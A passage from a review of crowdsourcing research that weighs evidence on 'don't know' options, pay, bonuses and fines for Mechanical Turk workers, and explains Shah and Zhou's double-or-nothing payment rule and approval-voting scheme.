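| Mechanical Turk | −0.33 | +0.30 | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| CCES | −0.14 | −0.06 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Google Surveys | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |

For every 100 Mechanical Turk workers, encouraging guesses produced 33 fewer "don't knows", 30 more right answers and only three more wrong ones. Random guessing would have produced 11 more right answers and 22 more wrong ones. The other platforms showed no such gain.

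Taken literally, the Mechanical Turk result means that workers knew the answer to about nine in ten of the questions they would otherwise have declined. That is hard to believe, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.47 extra right answers. The lower end is barely above random guessing. The result is reasonable evidence that workers were holding back some knowledge, but not that they were holding back nearly all of it.

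The results from the other two platforms are weaker evidence than they appear. Encouragement to guess hardly changed how often those respondents said "don't know", so it could have revealed little hidden knowledge. Even if every abandoned "don't know" had concealed a right answer, right answers would have risen by only 0.14 on the CCES and 0.12 on Google Surveys, less than the margin of error of about 0.2 either way. Weighting the CCES sample to match the population gives a better test. "Don't knows" then fell by 0.36 and right answers rose by 0.10, close to the 0.12 expected from random guessing. This supports Luskin and Bullock, but it also makes the contrast with Mechanical Turk less certain. In the weighted data, the difference in right answers between the CCES and Mechanical Turk is statistically significant only after adjustment for demographics.

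The same regressions bear on Mondak's worry about boldness. Men gave 0.70 more right answers than comparable women and 0.36 fewer "don't knows". Women's extra "don't knows" would account for about half of the gap in right answers if they had known the answer every time, and about a sixth if they would otherwise have guessed at random.

### Did quality checks teach workers to hold back?

Brown and Pope attribute the result on Mechanical Turk to workers' experience. They argue that attention checks and other quality controls had trained workers to avoid errors, and that this habit carried over to a political quiz. The quiz itself gave workers no financial reason for caution, because it paid everyone a flat $0.40 and did not vary the penalty for a wrong answer.

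One might expect people who fear errors to say "don't know" more often than others when a survey invites them to. They didn't. Among respondents whom the researchers encouraged to say it, Mechanical Turk workers averaged 0.91 "don't knows", against about 0.99 on the CCES and 1.03 on Google Surveys. The platforms differed in how people reacted to encouragement to guess, and even there the difference in "don't knows" was only marginally significant in the main regressions. (It was clearer in an alternative model designed for counts, but disappeared on the CCES once the researchers applied survey weights.)

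The explanation could still be right if the workers knew more to begin with, because knowledgeable people who are cautious could say "don't know" about as often as less knowledgeable people who are not. After adjustment for age, sex, education and party, the workers did get slightly more questions right than respondents on the other platforms.

Other explanations fit equally well. Workers used to attention checks may follow instructions more closely, admitting ignorance when a survey invites it and working out an answer when it asks for one. Some workers told to give an answer may have looked it up, a known problem with online knowledge quizzes, which would increase right answers but not wrong ones. Brown and Pope gave everyone one instruction or the other, with no neutral group, so their results do not show what workers do without either prompt.

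The way approval rates are calculated also doesn't support their account. Another rejection would usually have done the least harm to the approval rates of workers with the most experience of quality checks. If these workers were the most cautious, they were acting on something other than that harm. This is possible, since Silberman, Irani and Ross found that workers seemed to care more about what was fair and reasonable than about maximising their earnings. Comparing new and experienced workers under different rejection rules would test this more directly.

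### Whether to offer the option

Requesters who need photographs labelled gain more from cautious workers than survey researchers do. If a worker skips a bird that is hard to identify, the requester can show it to someone else, as happened with the returned questions in *Crowd IQ*. The threat of rejection slowed that project but may have helped match questions with people who could answer them. A survey loses information when someone who half-knows the answer chooses "don't know". The value of a guess to the combined label also depends on how many other workers answer and how the requester combines their votes.

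Removing the option also has drawbacks. Elkjær and Wlezien randomly offered or withheld "don't know" on eight political opinion questions in a survey of 4,810 Americans on Prolific. People who had the option were more confident in the answers they gave. Offering it changed the overall balance of opinion on only some issues, usually by one to three percentage points, but it made a larger difference to the gaps between groups on issues that few people follow. One respondent, who answered "don't know" about the estate tax and was then asked the same question without that option, told the researchers to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid". Because opinion questions have no right answer, the study provides little evidence about hidden knowledge, but it does show that some people will give an answer they don't believe in when asked to choose.

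The older objection to offering a "don't know" option is that it lets people avoid thinking. Elkjær and Wlezien trace this objection to influential interview research from around 1990, in which offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. Crowd workers paid a flat fee have even more reason than interviewees to choose the quickest answer.

A requester can avoid much of the dilemma by offering "don't know", then asking workers who choose it for their best guess and storing those guesses separately. The requester can use the guesses if they do better than chance on the gold questions and discard them otherwise. Either way, the share of workers who chose "don't know" helps show which photographs are hard. The instructions should say that neither a "don't know" nor an honest mistake will lead to rejection, because a worker who has lost fees over a faulty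 form has no reason to assume this. On Mechanical Turk, that promise would also have made careless guessing safer, so the requester would have needed another way to catch spammers.

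## Experiments on pay levels, bonuses and fines

Requesters could also influence answers by raising pay, adding a bonus for accuracy or deducting money for errors. Researchers tried all three on Mechanical Turk. Few of their tasks let workers skip a question, so most of the experiments show how pay affects accuracy but not how it affects the decision to guess.

### Higher pay for the same work

In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led workers to do more work but not better work. They attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a price by the first figure one sees. Workers who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, and at every pay level workers thought a fair price was higher than what they had received. On this account, the better-paid workers did not feel better paid, so they had no more reason than the others to try hard.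 Paying a quota rate, for each completed set of work, produced better work for less money than paying a piece rate, for each item.

More money may even make answers worse. For their intelligence-test questions, Kosinski and colleagues offered 1, 5, 10 or 20 cents for a right answer, with nothing for a wrong one and no threat of rejection. Scores rose between 1 and 5 cents and then fell, and the score at 20 cents was not significantly different from the score at 1 cent. The work took more than 18 hours at 1 cent and 15 minutes at 20 cents. (The paper also puts the gain in IQ points per minute at 14 times, but those durations imply a gain of about 70 times.)

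Kosinski and colleagues suggest that the higher rewards attracted careless workers or put people under pressure. The first explanation is consistent with the expected payoff from guessing. If the time needed to answer is worth half a cent, a blind guess among the eight options loses about 0.4 cents on average when a right answer pays 1 cent, gains 0.1 cents when it pays 5, and gains 2 cents when it pays 20. Because workers could return hard questions, the scores do not show whether pay changed their effort or their willingness to answer. The evidence is also weak because the whole study had only 175 workers and no random assignment.

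In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues found that higher pay improved the work. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone accepted the task for 50 cents before the researchers randomly assigned the pay schemes. One group received nothing extra, another received an extra dollar regardless of performance, and a third could earn the dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers given the unconditional dollar found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those paid only 50 cents.

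Workers put in more effort when offered a bonus that did not depend on their performance. Ho and colleagues suspected that this was because workers did not regard any payment as certain, since a requester could always reject poor work. To test this, they told half the workers in each group that finding a single mistake would guarantee payment, and they placed the first mistake before the third line. The guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional dollar. It made no significant difference to workers who had a 75% target.

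In the model that Ho and colleagues propose, a worker chooses the quality of work *q* that maximises

*F* × P(fee | *q*) + *G* × P(bonus | *q*) − *C*(*q*),

where *F* is the fee, *G* is the bonus and *C* is the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about being paid for work of that quality. Suppose a worker thinks that careful proofreading raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%. The extra care is worth 7.5 cents if the payment is 50 cents, and 22.5 cents if it is $1.50. A guarantee makes acceptance practically certain at any quality, so care earns nothing more.

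This could explain why earlier studies found no effect of pay on quality. According to Ho and colleagues, the tasks in those studies were either so easy that badly paid workers also did them well, or came with instructions that may have shown workers what the requester would accept. It also means that "flat pay" on Mechanical Turk still depended partly on whether the requester accepted the work.

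Another possible explanation was gratitude, since workers had learned about the dollar only after accepting the task. Ho and colleagues tested this with 800 newly recruited workers, who judged whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. Workers paid $1.50 got more pairs right than workers paid 50 cents, and it made no significant difference whether they knew about the full amount in advance or received a dollar of it as a surprise.

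### Bonuses for accuracy

In the proofreading experiment, the dollar for reaching the 75% target also led workers to find 1.3 more mistakes. It cost less than the unconditional dollar because many workers missed the target, so average pay was 97 cents instead of $1.50. In the image experiment, workers who could earn a dollar by judging at least 80% of the pairs correctly outperformed every other group, including those paid a flat $1.50.

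The level of the target seems to matter little unless it is extreme. In a further proofreading experiment with 585 workers, Ho and colleagues found similar gains when workers had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found, though the gain at 25% was not quite significant. They found no clear gain when workers had to find all of them. Workers with the 25% target did much better than those who had to find five mistakes, although 25% of 20 mistakes is also five. The vaguer percentage target may have helped because workers did not know how many mistakes there were, so some may have aimed higher than necessary to be safe.

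The size of the bonus matters more. Ho and colleagues compared bonuses of 5 cents, 50 cents and a dollar on top of the 50-cent fee. The smallest did not improve the work, but across the range workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. This helps to explain two earlier results. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 incentive schemes and saw little variation in quality, but their performance bonus was only 3 cents on a fee of 30 cents. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013), bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents all produced work of similar quality. But the fee was one cent, so even the smallest bonus was four times the fee, and the experiment had no group without a bonus for comparison.

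Yin, Chen and Sun did find that when workers completed two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second task had a higher bonus and fell if it had a lower one. Like Mason and Watts, they interpret their result as anchoring, with workers judging the second bonus against the first. A requester who starts with a high bonus and then cuts it may therefore get worse work than one who pays the lower bonus throughout, although the experiment covered only two tasks.

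Robertson and Yoon (2019), in *You Get What You Pay For*, varied the fee and the bonus separately. Four groups of 250 workers answered four maths and six logic questions. The lowest-paid group received 50 cents and averaged 5.2 right answers out of ten. The table shows how many more the other groups got right, after adjustment for age, sex, education and income.

| Pay | Extra right answers, all ten questions | Maths | Logic | Average pay per right answer |
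|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents, plus 10 cents per right answer | +0.58 | +0.39 | +0.18 (not significant) | 14 cents |
| $1.50 | +0.75 | +0.17 (not significant) | +0.59 | 25 cents |
| $1.25, plus 10 cents per right answer | +1.05 | +0.42 | +0.63 | about 30 cents |

The bonus mainly improved the maths answers, and the higher fee mainly improved the logic answers. Robertson and Yoon conclude that bonuses make workers try harder, while a high fee makes them read more carefully. They suggest this is partly because workers see a generous fee as a sign of high standards and so fear rejection more. Ho and colleagues reached a similar explanation from different evidence.

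The distinction between effort and attention is less convincing. Spotting differences between images largely requires attention, yet an accuracy bonus worked better on that task than a high flat fee. The bonus schemes also changed total pay: workers on the first bonus scheme earned 83 cents on average, while the comparison group earned 50. The experiment was not randomised either. Robertson and Yoon posted the four versions on different days in December 2018 and barred anyone who had taken an earlier one. The lowest-paid group, which came first, had the most people with postgraduate education. Robertson and Yoon argue that this would have made the measured differences smaller.

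Guessing probably contributed little to these gains. Nine of the ten questions required a typed answer, so a blind guess had little chance of being right. Some workers typed that they did not know the answer or could not remember the formula. These responses counted the same as wrong guesses in both the scores and the bonus.

Proofreading gave workers more freedom to skip words they were unsure about. The bonus depended on finding mistakes, with no stated penalty for reporting a correct word as misspelled. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from workers reporting more doubtful words rather than reading more closely. Ho and colleagues counted only the true mistakes that workers found, so their measure cannot show how much each contributed.

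Bonuses with a pass mark can encourage guessing even when they deter spammers. A worker who clicks at random on 20 image pairs has only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right, so the bonus is worth almost nothing to a spammer. But a worker who is still unsure about one pair after looking carefully loses nothing by guessing. Suppose a bonus requires correct labels on at least eight of ten gold photographs, and a worker is sure of seven. With three labels to choose from, guessing on the other three gives a 70% chance of earning the bonus, while skipping them gives none.

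*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses a contract for companies that pay people to label data. The annotator always receives a base salary, and gets a fixed bonus for passing a statistical test based on the gold questions. Whether this contract rewards skipping questions depends on how the test treats blanks. If it counts only attempted questions, an unsure annotator can do better by skipping some.

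### Tasks where effort makes little difference

Ho and colleagues also tried two tasks in which a bonus did not clearly help. In one, 220 workers transcribed two handwritten passages. Some were offered a $1 bonus for getting 90% of the words right in one of the passages, but were not told which one. Workers who were not offered the bonus were already 95% accurate, which left little room for improvement. On the harder passage, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

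In the other task, another 400 workers transcribed ten short recordings of people with heavy accents. Those without a bonus got 75% of the words right, which left plenty of room for improvement. Offering a $1 bonus for 80%, 85% or 90% accuracy made no significant difference, probably because workers could not make out the remaining words however hard they listened. The bonus gave them a reason to guess at those words, but any extra guesses were seldom right.

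Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if trying harder produces better work, and they used time as a rough measure of effort. Among workers without a bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more spelling mistakes found and 0.17 more image pairs judged correctly, but time had no significant relationship with accuracy in either transcription task. Camerer and Hogarth had drawn a similar conclusion from 74 papers on laboratory experiments, in which performance pay helped with memory, clerical work and problem-solving. Ho and colleagues therefore advise requesters to run a small fixed-fee trial before offering a bonus, to check whether slower workers do better.

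This test is useful but can mislead. Slower workers may do better because they are more conscientious, in which case paying others to slow down might not help. Pay can also improve answers without increasing the time workers spend, and the test would miss that improvement. In Robertson and Yoon's study, three of the four groups each spent about six and a half minutes on the questions, but their scores differed considerably. A more direct test would be to offer the bonus to a random half of a small group and compare the two halves' answers.

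The broader evidence on incentives is less encouraging than these experiments. A meta-analysis of economics experiments by Irsova and co-authors found that financial incentives had a zero or tiny effect on performance in field experiments, after correction for publication bias (the tendency for positive results to be published more often). The effect in laboratory experiments was positive but weak. An average over many tasks can hide gains on tasks where extra effort improves performance, but the analysis is still a reason to be cautious about the proofreading results, several of which were only just significant. The image experiment gave clearer evidence for a bonus.

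Recent work on crowd pay still treats bonus size as something to test for each task. UCLA Anderson Review describes a method by Nur Kaynar and Auyon Siddiq for estimating how workers' output responds to a bonus. In their trial on Mechanical Turk, a bonus could improve the quality of work. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, warns that a large bonus may not produce better work and recommends pilot studies. It also advises researchers to choose a performance measure that reflects the task's purpose, since people may otherwise pursue the bonus in ways that bias the results.

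### Fines

Fines in these experiments were deductions from money the requester had promised. Harris tested them in a 2011 experiment that Ho and colleagues cite as evidence for performance pay. Workers judged 48 résumés for three management jobs, either rating each from 1 to 5 or marking it as relevant or not. An experienced recruitment director's ratings served as the answer key.

The basic pay was six cents per résumé. Some workers could also earn a bonus of six cents in the rating task, or three in the simpler one, for each judgement that matched the director's. Others would lose three cents for each mismatch. A third group could earn six cents for each match and lose three for each mismatch, but the deduction applied only if more than half of their judgements were mismatches. Each version started with 100 workers. The table gives the F-score, which combines the share of suitable résumés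 that workers picked out with the share of their picks that were suitable, and has a maximum of 1.

| Pay scheme | Rating from 1 to 5 | Relevant or not |
|---|---|---|
| Six cents only | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Bonus for matching | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Deduction for not matching | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Bonuses worked better than fines, and fines worked better than flat pay. The flat-pay workers were a low baseline. The director considered 17 of the 48 résumés suitable, so marking them by tossing a coin would give an F-score of about 0.41. The flat-pay workers' picks were still better than random, since 47% were suitable, against 35% for random picks. Workers under all three incentive schemes also took longer over each résumé than the flat-pay workers, which suggests they put in more effort.

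The comparison between bonuses and fines is harder to interpret, because the bonus schemes paid more. In the simpler task, both schemes gave workers the same incentive to be right, since a match was worth three cents more than a mismatch. But the bonus scheme offered nine cents for a match and six for a mismatch, while the fine scheme offered six and three. The extra three cents may have affected the results, as may the wording or the kind of worker each version attracted. Harris also never reduced anyone's pay, so the experiment tested only the threat of a fine.

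Workers had to rate every résumé, but the fine seems to have changed how they answered when unsure. On the five-point scale, ratings from workers facing deductions were more tightly clustered around the middle. If the director most often gave middling ratings, a worker with no opinion about a candidate had the best chance of avoiding a fine by choosing one. That rating would protect the worker's pay but, much like a skipped answer, would give the requester no information about the candidate.

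Shaw, Horton and Chen's 14 schemes included a reward for accuracy, a reward for agreeing with other workers, a fine for inaccuracy and a fine for disagreeing. Of these four, only the fine for disagreeing produced significantly better work than the control. Only three cents were at stake, so the result is weak evidence about larger fines. One success among so many schemes could also be luck. Another scheme that did well combined money with a request to think about how other workers would respond, which suggests that thinking about other workers may have helped more than the threat of losing three cents.

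De Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues (2017), in *Bonus versus penalty*, isolated the effect of wording by offering 853 Mechanical Turk workers the same pay, described in different ways. The workers spent ten minutes encoding words by replacing letters with numbers. Some were offered a 50-cent fee plus a $1.50 bonus for reaching a target. Others were offered a $2 fee, with $1.50 deducted if they missed the target.

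The wording made no detectable difference. When workers knew the target, they encoded 39 words on average under the bonus and 38 under the penalty. When they knew only that the target came from other people's performance, the averages were 40 and 41. Money did affect them, since a separate group of 140 workers on a flat 50 cents encoded only 25 words. (That group could not earn the higher amount, so the gap reflects both the level of pay and the target.)

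Earlier laboratory experiments found that penalties worked better than bonuses, by about half a standard deviation in studies where people could not check whether they had reached the target. After adding their own results, de Quidt and colleagues estimated this effect at 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.003 for targets that people knew in advance. A later meta-analysis estimated that describing pay as a loss had a benefit of 0.16 standard deviations overall but only 0.02 in field experiments, and found signs of publication bias in the laboratory results. Prepaying a bonus and taking it back may do harm. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) tested this at 294 car dealerships and found strong, though imprecise, indications that it hurt performance.

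These results raise doubts about the prospect-theory model of crowd work, in which workers give losses more than twice the weight of gains. If a deduction felt that much worse than a missed bonus, workers facing one should have tried harder. De Quidt and colleagues found no such effect, even among the people who were most loss-averse in a separate lottery test. However, workers had to encode each word correctly before they could move on, so the experiment measured effort but not guessing. The word "penalty" might still make unsure workers skip a question, even if it does not make them encode words faster.

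### Looking up the answers

An accuracy bonus pays workers the same whether they remember an answer or look it up. Suppose a right answer earns ten cents and a search is certain to find it. For a worker who is 60% sure, searching adds four cents to the expected bonus, equal to the pay for 24 seconds of work at $6 an hour. For a worker choosing blindly among three options, it adds 6.7 cents, or 40 seconds' pay. People who know least therefore gain the most from searching, and a bonus may turn their guesses and "don't knows" into right answers that they looked up rather than already knew.

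*The Effects of Certain and Uncertain Incentives on Effort and Knowledge Accuracy* (2019) reports that certain and uncertain incentives both increased effort on political knowledge questions. In an online survey, that effort may include using a search engine, so researchers who want to measure what people know cannot tell from better scores alone whether people thought harder or looked the answers up. The maths gains from Robertson and Yoon's ten-cent bonus could also have come from looking things up, since a forgotten formula is easy to find.

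Some people look up answers even without a bonus. In a large national sample, Style and Jerit (2020) found that people who looked up answers described themselves as more politically engaged, and voting records showed that they overstated how often they voted. They may have wanted to look well informed. Clifford and Jerit (2016) conclude that looking up answers can distort estimates of political knowledge and make the questions a less valid measure of it.

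Researchers disagree about how common it is to search for answers. Clifford and Jerit cite a study by Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (2012) in which Mechanical Turk workers did no better than chance on difficult questions, which suggests that few had searched. Later research on paid workers has cast doubt on whether this is typical. People on a flat fee also have no financial reason to spend time searching, so a low rate among them would not show how often people search when each right answer earns money.

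For other requesters, looking things up is part of doing the job well. Someone who wants to know whether a photograph shows an owl or a falcon should benefit if a bonus leads workers to check a field guide.

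## Payment rules that reward skipping when unsure

Accuracy bonuses encourage unsure workers to guess. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, propose a payment rule that makes skipping the better choice whenever a worker's confidence is below a threshold the requester sets. A requester could implement the rule with Mechanical Turk's ordinary bonus payments.

### The double-or-nothing rule

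The requester chooses the threshold *T*, the number of gold questions *G* and the maximum bonus. The bonus starts at the maximum multiplied by *T*^*G*. Each right gold answer then multiplies it by 1/*T*, a skip leaves it unchanged and an error cuts it to zero, as in the prospect-theory model of spammers described earlier. With three gold questions, a maximum of 80 cents and *T* = ½, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer.

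If the requester wants workers to be at least 75% sure, the bonus starts at 80 × 0.75³ = 33.75 cents. It rises to 45 cents with one right answer, 60 with two and 80 with three.

Suppose a worker's confidence in the three answers is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Answering all three pays 80 cents if all three are correct and nothing otherwise, so the expected bonus is 80 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 34.6 cents. Skipping the last question lowers the maximum bonus to 60 cents but raises the expected bonus to 60 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 43.2 cents.

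An additive rule has the same threshold if it pays 26.7 cents for each right answer, 20 cents for each skip and nothing for an error. The table compares the expected bonus under the two rules.

| What the worker does | Double or nothing | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all three (confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.6) | 34.6 cents | 61.3 cents |
| Answers the first two, skips the last | 43.2 cents | 65.3 cents |
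| Skips all three | 33.8 cents | 60 cents |
| Guesses at random on yes-or-no questions | 10 cents | 40 cents |

Both rules make it worthwhile to skip the last question, but the additive rule pays far more to people who provide no information. A random guesser's expected bonus under that rule is 40 cents, however many gold questions there are, whereas under double-or-nothing it halves with each extra gold question. Shah and Zhou prove that, for a given maximum and threshold, no rule other than double-or-nothing that correctly rewards skipping pays random guessers so little.

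A spammer can still do better by clicking "I'm not sure" every time, which earns 33.75 cents in this example. Any rule of this kind must pay that person something, because if skipping everything paid nothing, a worker who was unsure of every question would lose nothing by guessing. The requester can only reduce the payment, for instance to 4.5 cents by using ten gold questions.

### Why it pays to skip below the threshold

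A payment rule is incentive compatible if workers expect to earn the most by answering as the requester wants. Here, the requester wants workers to give the answer they think is most likely when their confidence in it is above the threshold *T*, and to skip the question when their confidence is below *T*.

Suppose first that every question is gold, and that being right on one question does not affect the chance of being right on another. The expected bonus is then the starting sum multiplied by one factor for each question. A skip has a factor of 1. An answer given with confidence *p* has a factor of

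*p* × (1/*T*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*/*T*.

This factor is greater than 1 when *p* is above *T* and less than 1 when *p* is below it. Answering therefore raises the expected bonus only when *p* is above *T*, whatever the worker does on the other questions. The factor also grows with *p*, so a worker who answers should choose the option most likely to be right.

In practice only some questions are gold, and the worker does not know which. But the same choices maximise the expected bonus for any set of gold questions the requester might have picked, so they also maximise its average over all possible sets.

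The assumption of independence affects when a worker should skip. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2015, doubted that it held for honest workers, and Shah and Zhou replied that it was a simplification. Suppose all three gold photographs show the same species, and the worker is 60% sure that it is a falcon. The three answers will either all be correct or all be wrong. Answering every question earns 80 cents with a probability of 0.6, or 48 cents on average, while skipping them all earns 33.75 cents. The worker should therefore answer, even though 60% is well below the 75% threshold. Workers who confuse two similar species throughout a task could easily be in this position.

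### Why no other rule will do

Shah and Zhou add a condition they call "no free lunch", under which a worker who answers at least one gold question, and gets every answered one wrong, should receive the minimum payment. Double-or-nothing is the only incentive-compatible rule that meets this condition, even though the condition itself would let a requester forgive some errors by a worker who also gets something right.

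The proof starts with a worker whose confidence is exactly *T*. Such a worker must expect the same from answering as from skipping, since slightly more confidence should tip the choice one way and slightly less the other. So, for any given results on the other gold questions,

*T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

The equation must hold separately for each combination of results on the other questions, because the rule has to work however confident the worker is in those answers.

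If the minimum payment is zero, the no-free-lunch condition means that a worker who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest earns nothing. When the equation is applied to one of the skipped questions, the right-hand side is therefore zero. Payments cannot be negative, so both payments on the left must also be zero, and the worker would have earned nothing even by answering that question correctly. Repeating this step for the remaining questions shows that one wrong answer must always forfeit the whole bonus.

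If there are no errors, the equation reduces to *T* × (pay if right) = pay if skipped. So each right answer must multiply the bonus by 1/*T*, and the chosen maximum determines the starting amount.

A requester who wants a more forgiving rule has to give up the no-free-lunch condition. The additive rule violates this condition because, in the example above, it pays 40 cents to someone who skips two gold questions and gets the third wrong.

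### Nine tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested the rule between June and October 2013. In five multiple-choice tasks, workers identified the Golden Gate Bridge, dog breeds, flags, textures and former heads of government or state. In the other four, they transcribed licence plates, two passages of blurred text and short audio clips in various accents. Each task had a baseline version, a version with an "I'm not sure" option and double-or-nothing pay, and a version that asked for levels of confidence. Each version of each task had 35 workers, for a total of 945 worker-tasks. The confidence thresholds for answering in the skip version ranged from one third to two thirds.

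Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted, at a similar or lower total cost. But the error rate would also fall if workers simply left out the hardest questions, so Shah and Zhou compared majority votes in the five multiple-choice tasks, repeatedly drawing three to eleven workers at random. In most cases, the version with skipping produced fewer wrong labels, often no more than half as many.

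These results do not show how much the payment rule itself contributed, because the skip option and the pay changed together. Baseline workers could not skip and earned a fixed sum for each gold question they answered correctly. One NIPS reviewer thought the most likely explanation was that letting people skip improves the data. The two versions also differed in smaller ways. The maximum bonus was higher in the skip version (about 20 cents against 15 for the bridge task, and about $1 against 56 cents for dog breeds). In the bridge task, only the skip-version instructions warned workers that their work would be rejected if they left a question unmarked.

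In reply to the reviewer, Shah and Zhou cited three other experiments with more than 300 workers. These compared fixed pay with a multiplicative rule on the same interface, and the data differed significantly each time. They appear to be the approval-voting experiments described below, in which workers could choose several answers to a question. If so, they show that this type of payment rule can change how people answer, but they don't show how much it adds to the effect of a skip button.

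The paper's simulations give a rough idea of how much skipping alone might reduce errors. With five workers per question and a threshold of 75%, skipping reduced the error after majority voting by between 4% and 25% when workers' confidence varied smoothly. The reduction was 86% when workers either knew the answer for certain or tossed a coin. On Mechanical Turk, errors often fell by half, which is more than the smooth cases would predict. The baseline answers may have included many blind guesses, or the new rule may have made workers more careful as well as more willing to skip.

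All the workers had an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 100 completed tasks. Another reviewer pointed out that this left the rule's effect on spammers largely untested. Shah and Zhou answered that requesters commonly used the 95% filter, and guessed that the rule's advantage would be greater without it.

### Harsh, unfamiliar and dependent on gold questions

The rule can often leave careful workers with no bonus. If a worker is 90% sure of each of ten gold questions and the threshold is 75%, the worker should answer all ten. The probability of getting them all right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so this worker receives no bonus 65% of the time. With an 80-cent maximum, the expected bonus is 28 cents, compared with 58 cents for an equally accurate worker who faces only three gold questions.

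Shah and Zhou's defence is that workers do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so their hourly earnings soon approach the average. In this example, the standard deviation of a worker's total after 100 tasks would be about 14% of the expected total. That variation is tolerable, but someone trying a requester's work for the first time sees only one result. Shah and Zhou also show how to adjust the payments for risk-averse workers, though the requester would have to know how risk-averse they are. A simpler remedy is to split the work into smaller HITs. For the same worker, one HIT with nine gold questions has a 61% chance of paying no bonus, while three HITs with three gold questions each have only a 2% chance of paying no bonus at all.

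The second difficulty is that workers may not understand the rule. Shah and Zhou concede that nobody could be expected to understand it fully after a handful of tasks, and they doubt that moderate changes to the sums would have altered their results much. They argue that the exact formula would matter in the long run, once a platform had adopted the rule and workers began looking for ways to exploit it. This is a reasonable argument for the theory, but it also implies that workers in 2013 were responding mainly to a simple message, that errors were very costly and "I'm not sure" was safe. A cruder rule with the same message might have worked as well.

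Even that message depends on the wording. The instructions for the bridge task told workers that marking "I'm not sure" would not affect the bonus. A NIPS reviewer objected that skipping does reduce the amount a worker can earn, and Shah and Zhou replied that the instructions described the rule correctly. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, describe the same payments as a bonus that shrinks with each skip. If people dislike losses, they may skip less when the payments are described this way.

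Gold questions also cost money. The requester has to find out the answers in advance, then pay workers to answer questions that provide no new labels. Gold questions made up between 6% (flags) and 22% (licence plates) of the questions in the nine tasks. Using more of them makes pay more variable for the 90%-sure worker, raising the chance of no bonus from 27% with three gold questions to 65% with ten, although Shah and Zhou write that it would make pay less variable.

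Workers might also identify the gold questions by comparing their answers and bonuses, since a bonus of zero reveals that at least one gold answer was wrong. When a reviewer raised this, Shah and Zhou replied that every incentive-compatible rule reveals some information, and that there was little evidence that workers cheated together on commercial platforms. Their rule reveals less than an additive one because it pays the same amount for one error as for five.

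### Confidence levels and approval voting

A skip button only separates answered questions from skipped ones, so the requester cannot tell an answer the worker was 76% sure of from one the worker was certain of. In the third version of their tasks, Shah and Zhou asked workers to say how sure they were and made the payment depend on it. The table shows the multipliers in the bridge task and the range of confidence in which each choice maximises the expected bonus.

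| Choice | If right | If wrong | Best when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely sure" | × 1.5 | × 0 | above 83% |
| "Moderately sure" | × 1.4 | × 0.5 | between 56% and 83% |
| "I don't know" | × 1 (no answer given) | × 1 (no answer given) | below 56% |

The ranges come from comparing expected multipliers. "Moderately sure" beats "I don't know" when 1.4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which means *p* is above 0.56. "Absolutely sure" is best when 1.5*p* is greater than the same sum.

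Workers' more confident answers were more accurate. Shah and Zhou did not report majority votes for this version, and they left open how best to combine answers with different levels of confidence.

The middle option also weakens the protection against spammers. Someone who tosses a coin and marks "moderately sure" keeps an average of 95% of the bonus at each gold question, or 86% after three. Someone who marks "absolutely sure" instead keeps an average of 42% after three. Skipping still pays better than either, but the penalty for guessing with "moderately sure" is very small.

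Approval voting collects another kind of partial knowledge by letting workers tick every option they think could be right. In an example from Shah, Zhou and Peres, one worker has narrowed an animal down to a cheetah or a leopard, and another to a cheetah or a jaguar. If each could pick only one, the requester might receive "leopard" and "jaguar". With approval voting, both workers would tick "cheetah".

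Workers could tick every option to be safe if the payment rule didn't penalize it. Shah and colleagues start with the maximum bonus, reduce it by a fixed percentage for each wrong option ticked on a gold question, and cut it to zero if the worker leaves out the right one. Suppose there is one gold photograph, the maximum is 10 cents and the reduction is 20%. A worker thinks there is a 60% chance that the bird is an owl, a 30% chance that it is a falcon and a 10% chance that it is a parrot. Ticking only "owl" earns 6 cents on average. Adding "falcon" raises the average to 7.2 cents, because the worker has a 90% chance of earning 8 cents. Adding "parrot" as well lowers it to 6.4 cents.

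In general, the worker should tick options from most to least likely, as long as each new option accounts for more than 20% of the combined probability of all ticked options, including itself. "Falcon" accounts for 0.3/0.9, or 33%, and "parrot" for only 10%.

No payment rule can make it worthwhile for workers to tick every option that has any chance of being right. A worker who is certain of the answer must earn more by ticking one option than by ticking two. But then a worker who is almost certain will also earn more on average by leaving out a second option whose probability is small enough. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that workers treat very small probabilities as zero. Under that assumption, their rule is incentive compatible and pays less than any other such rule to a worker who ticks everything.

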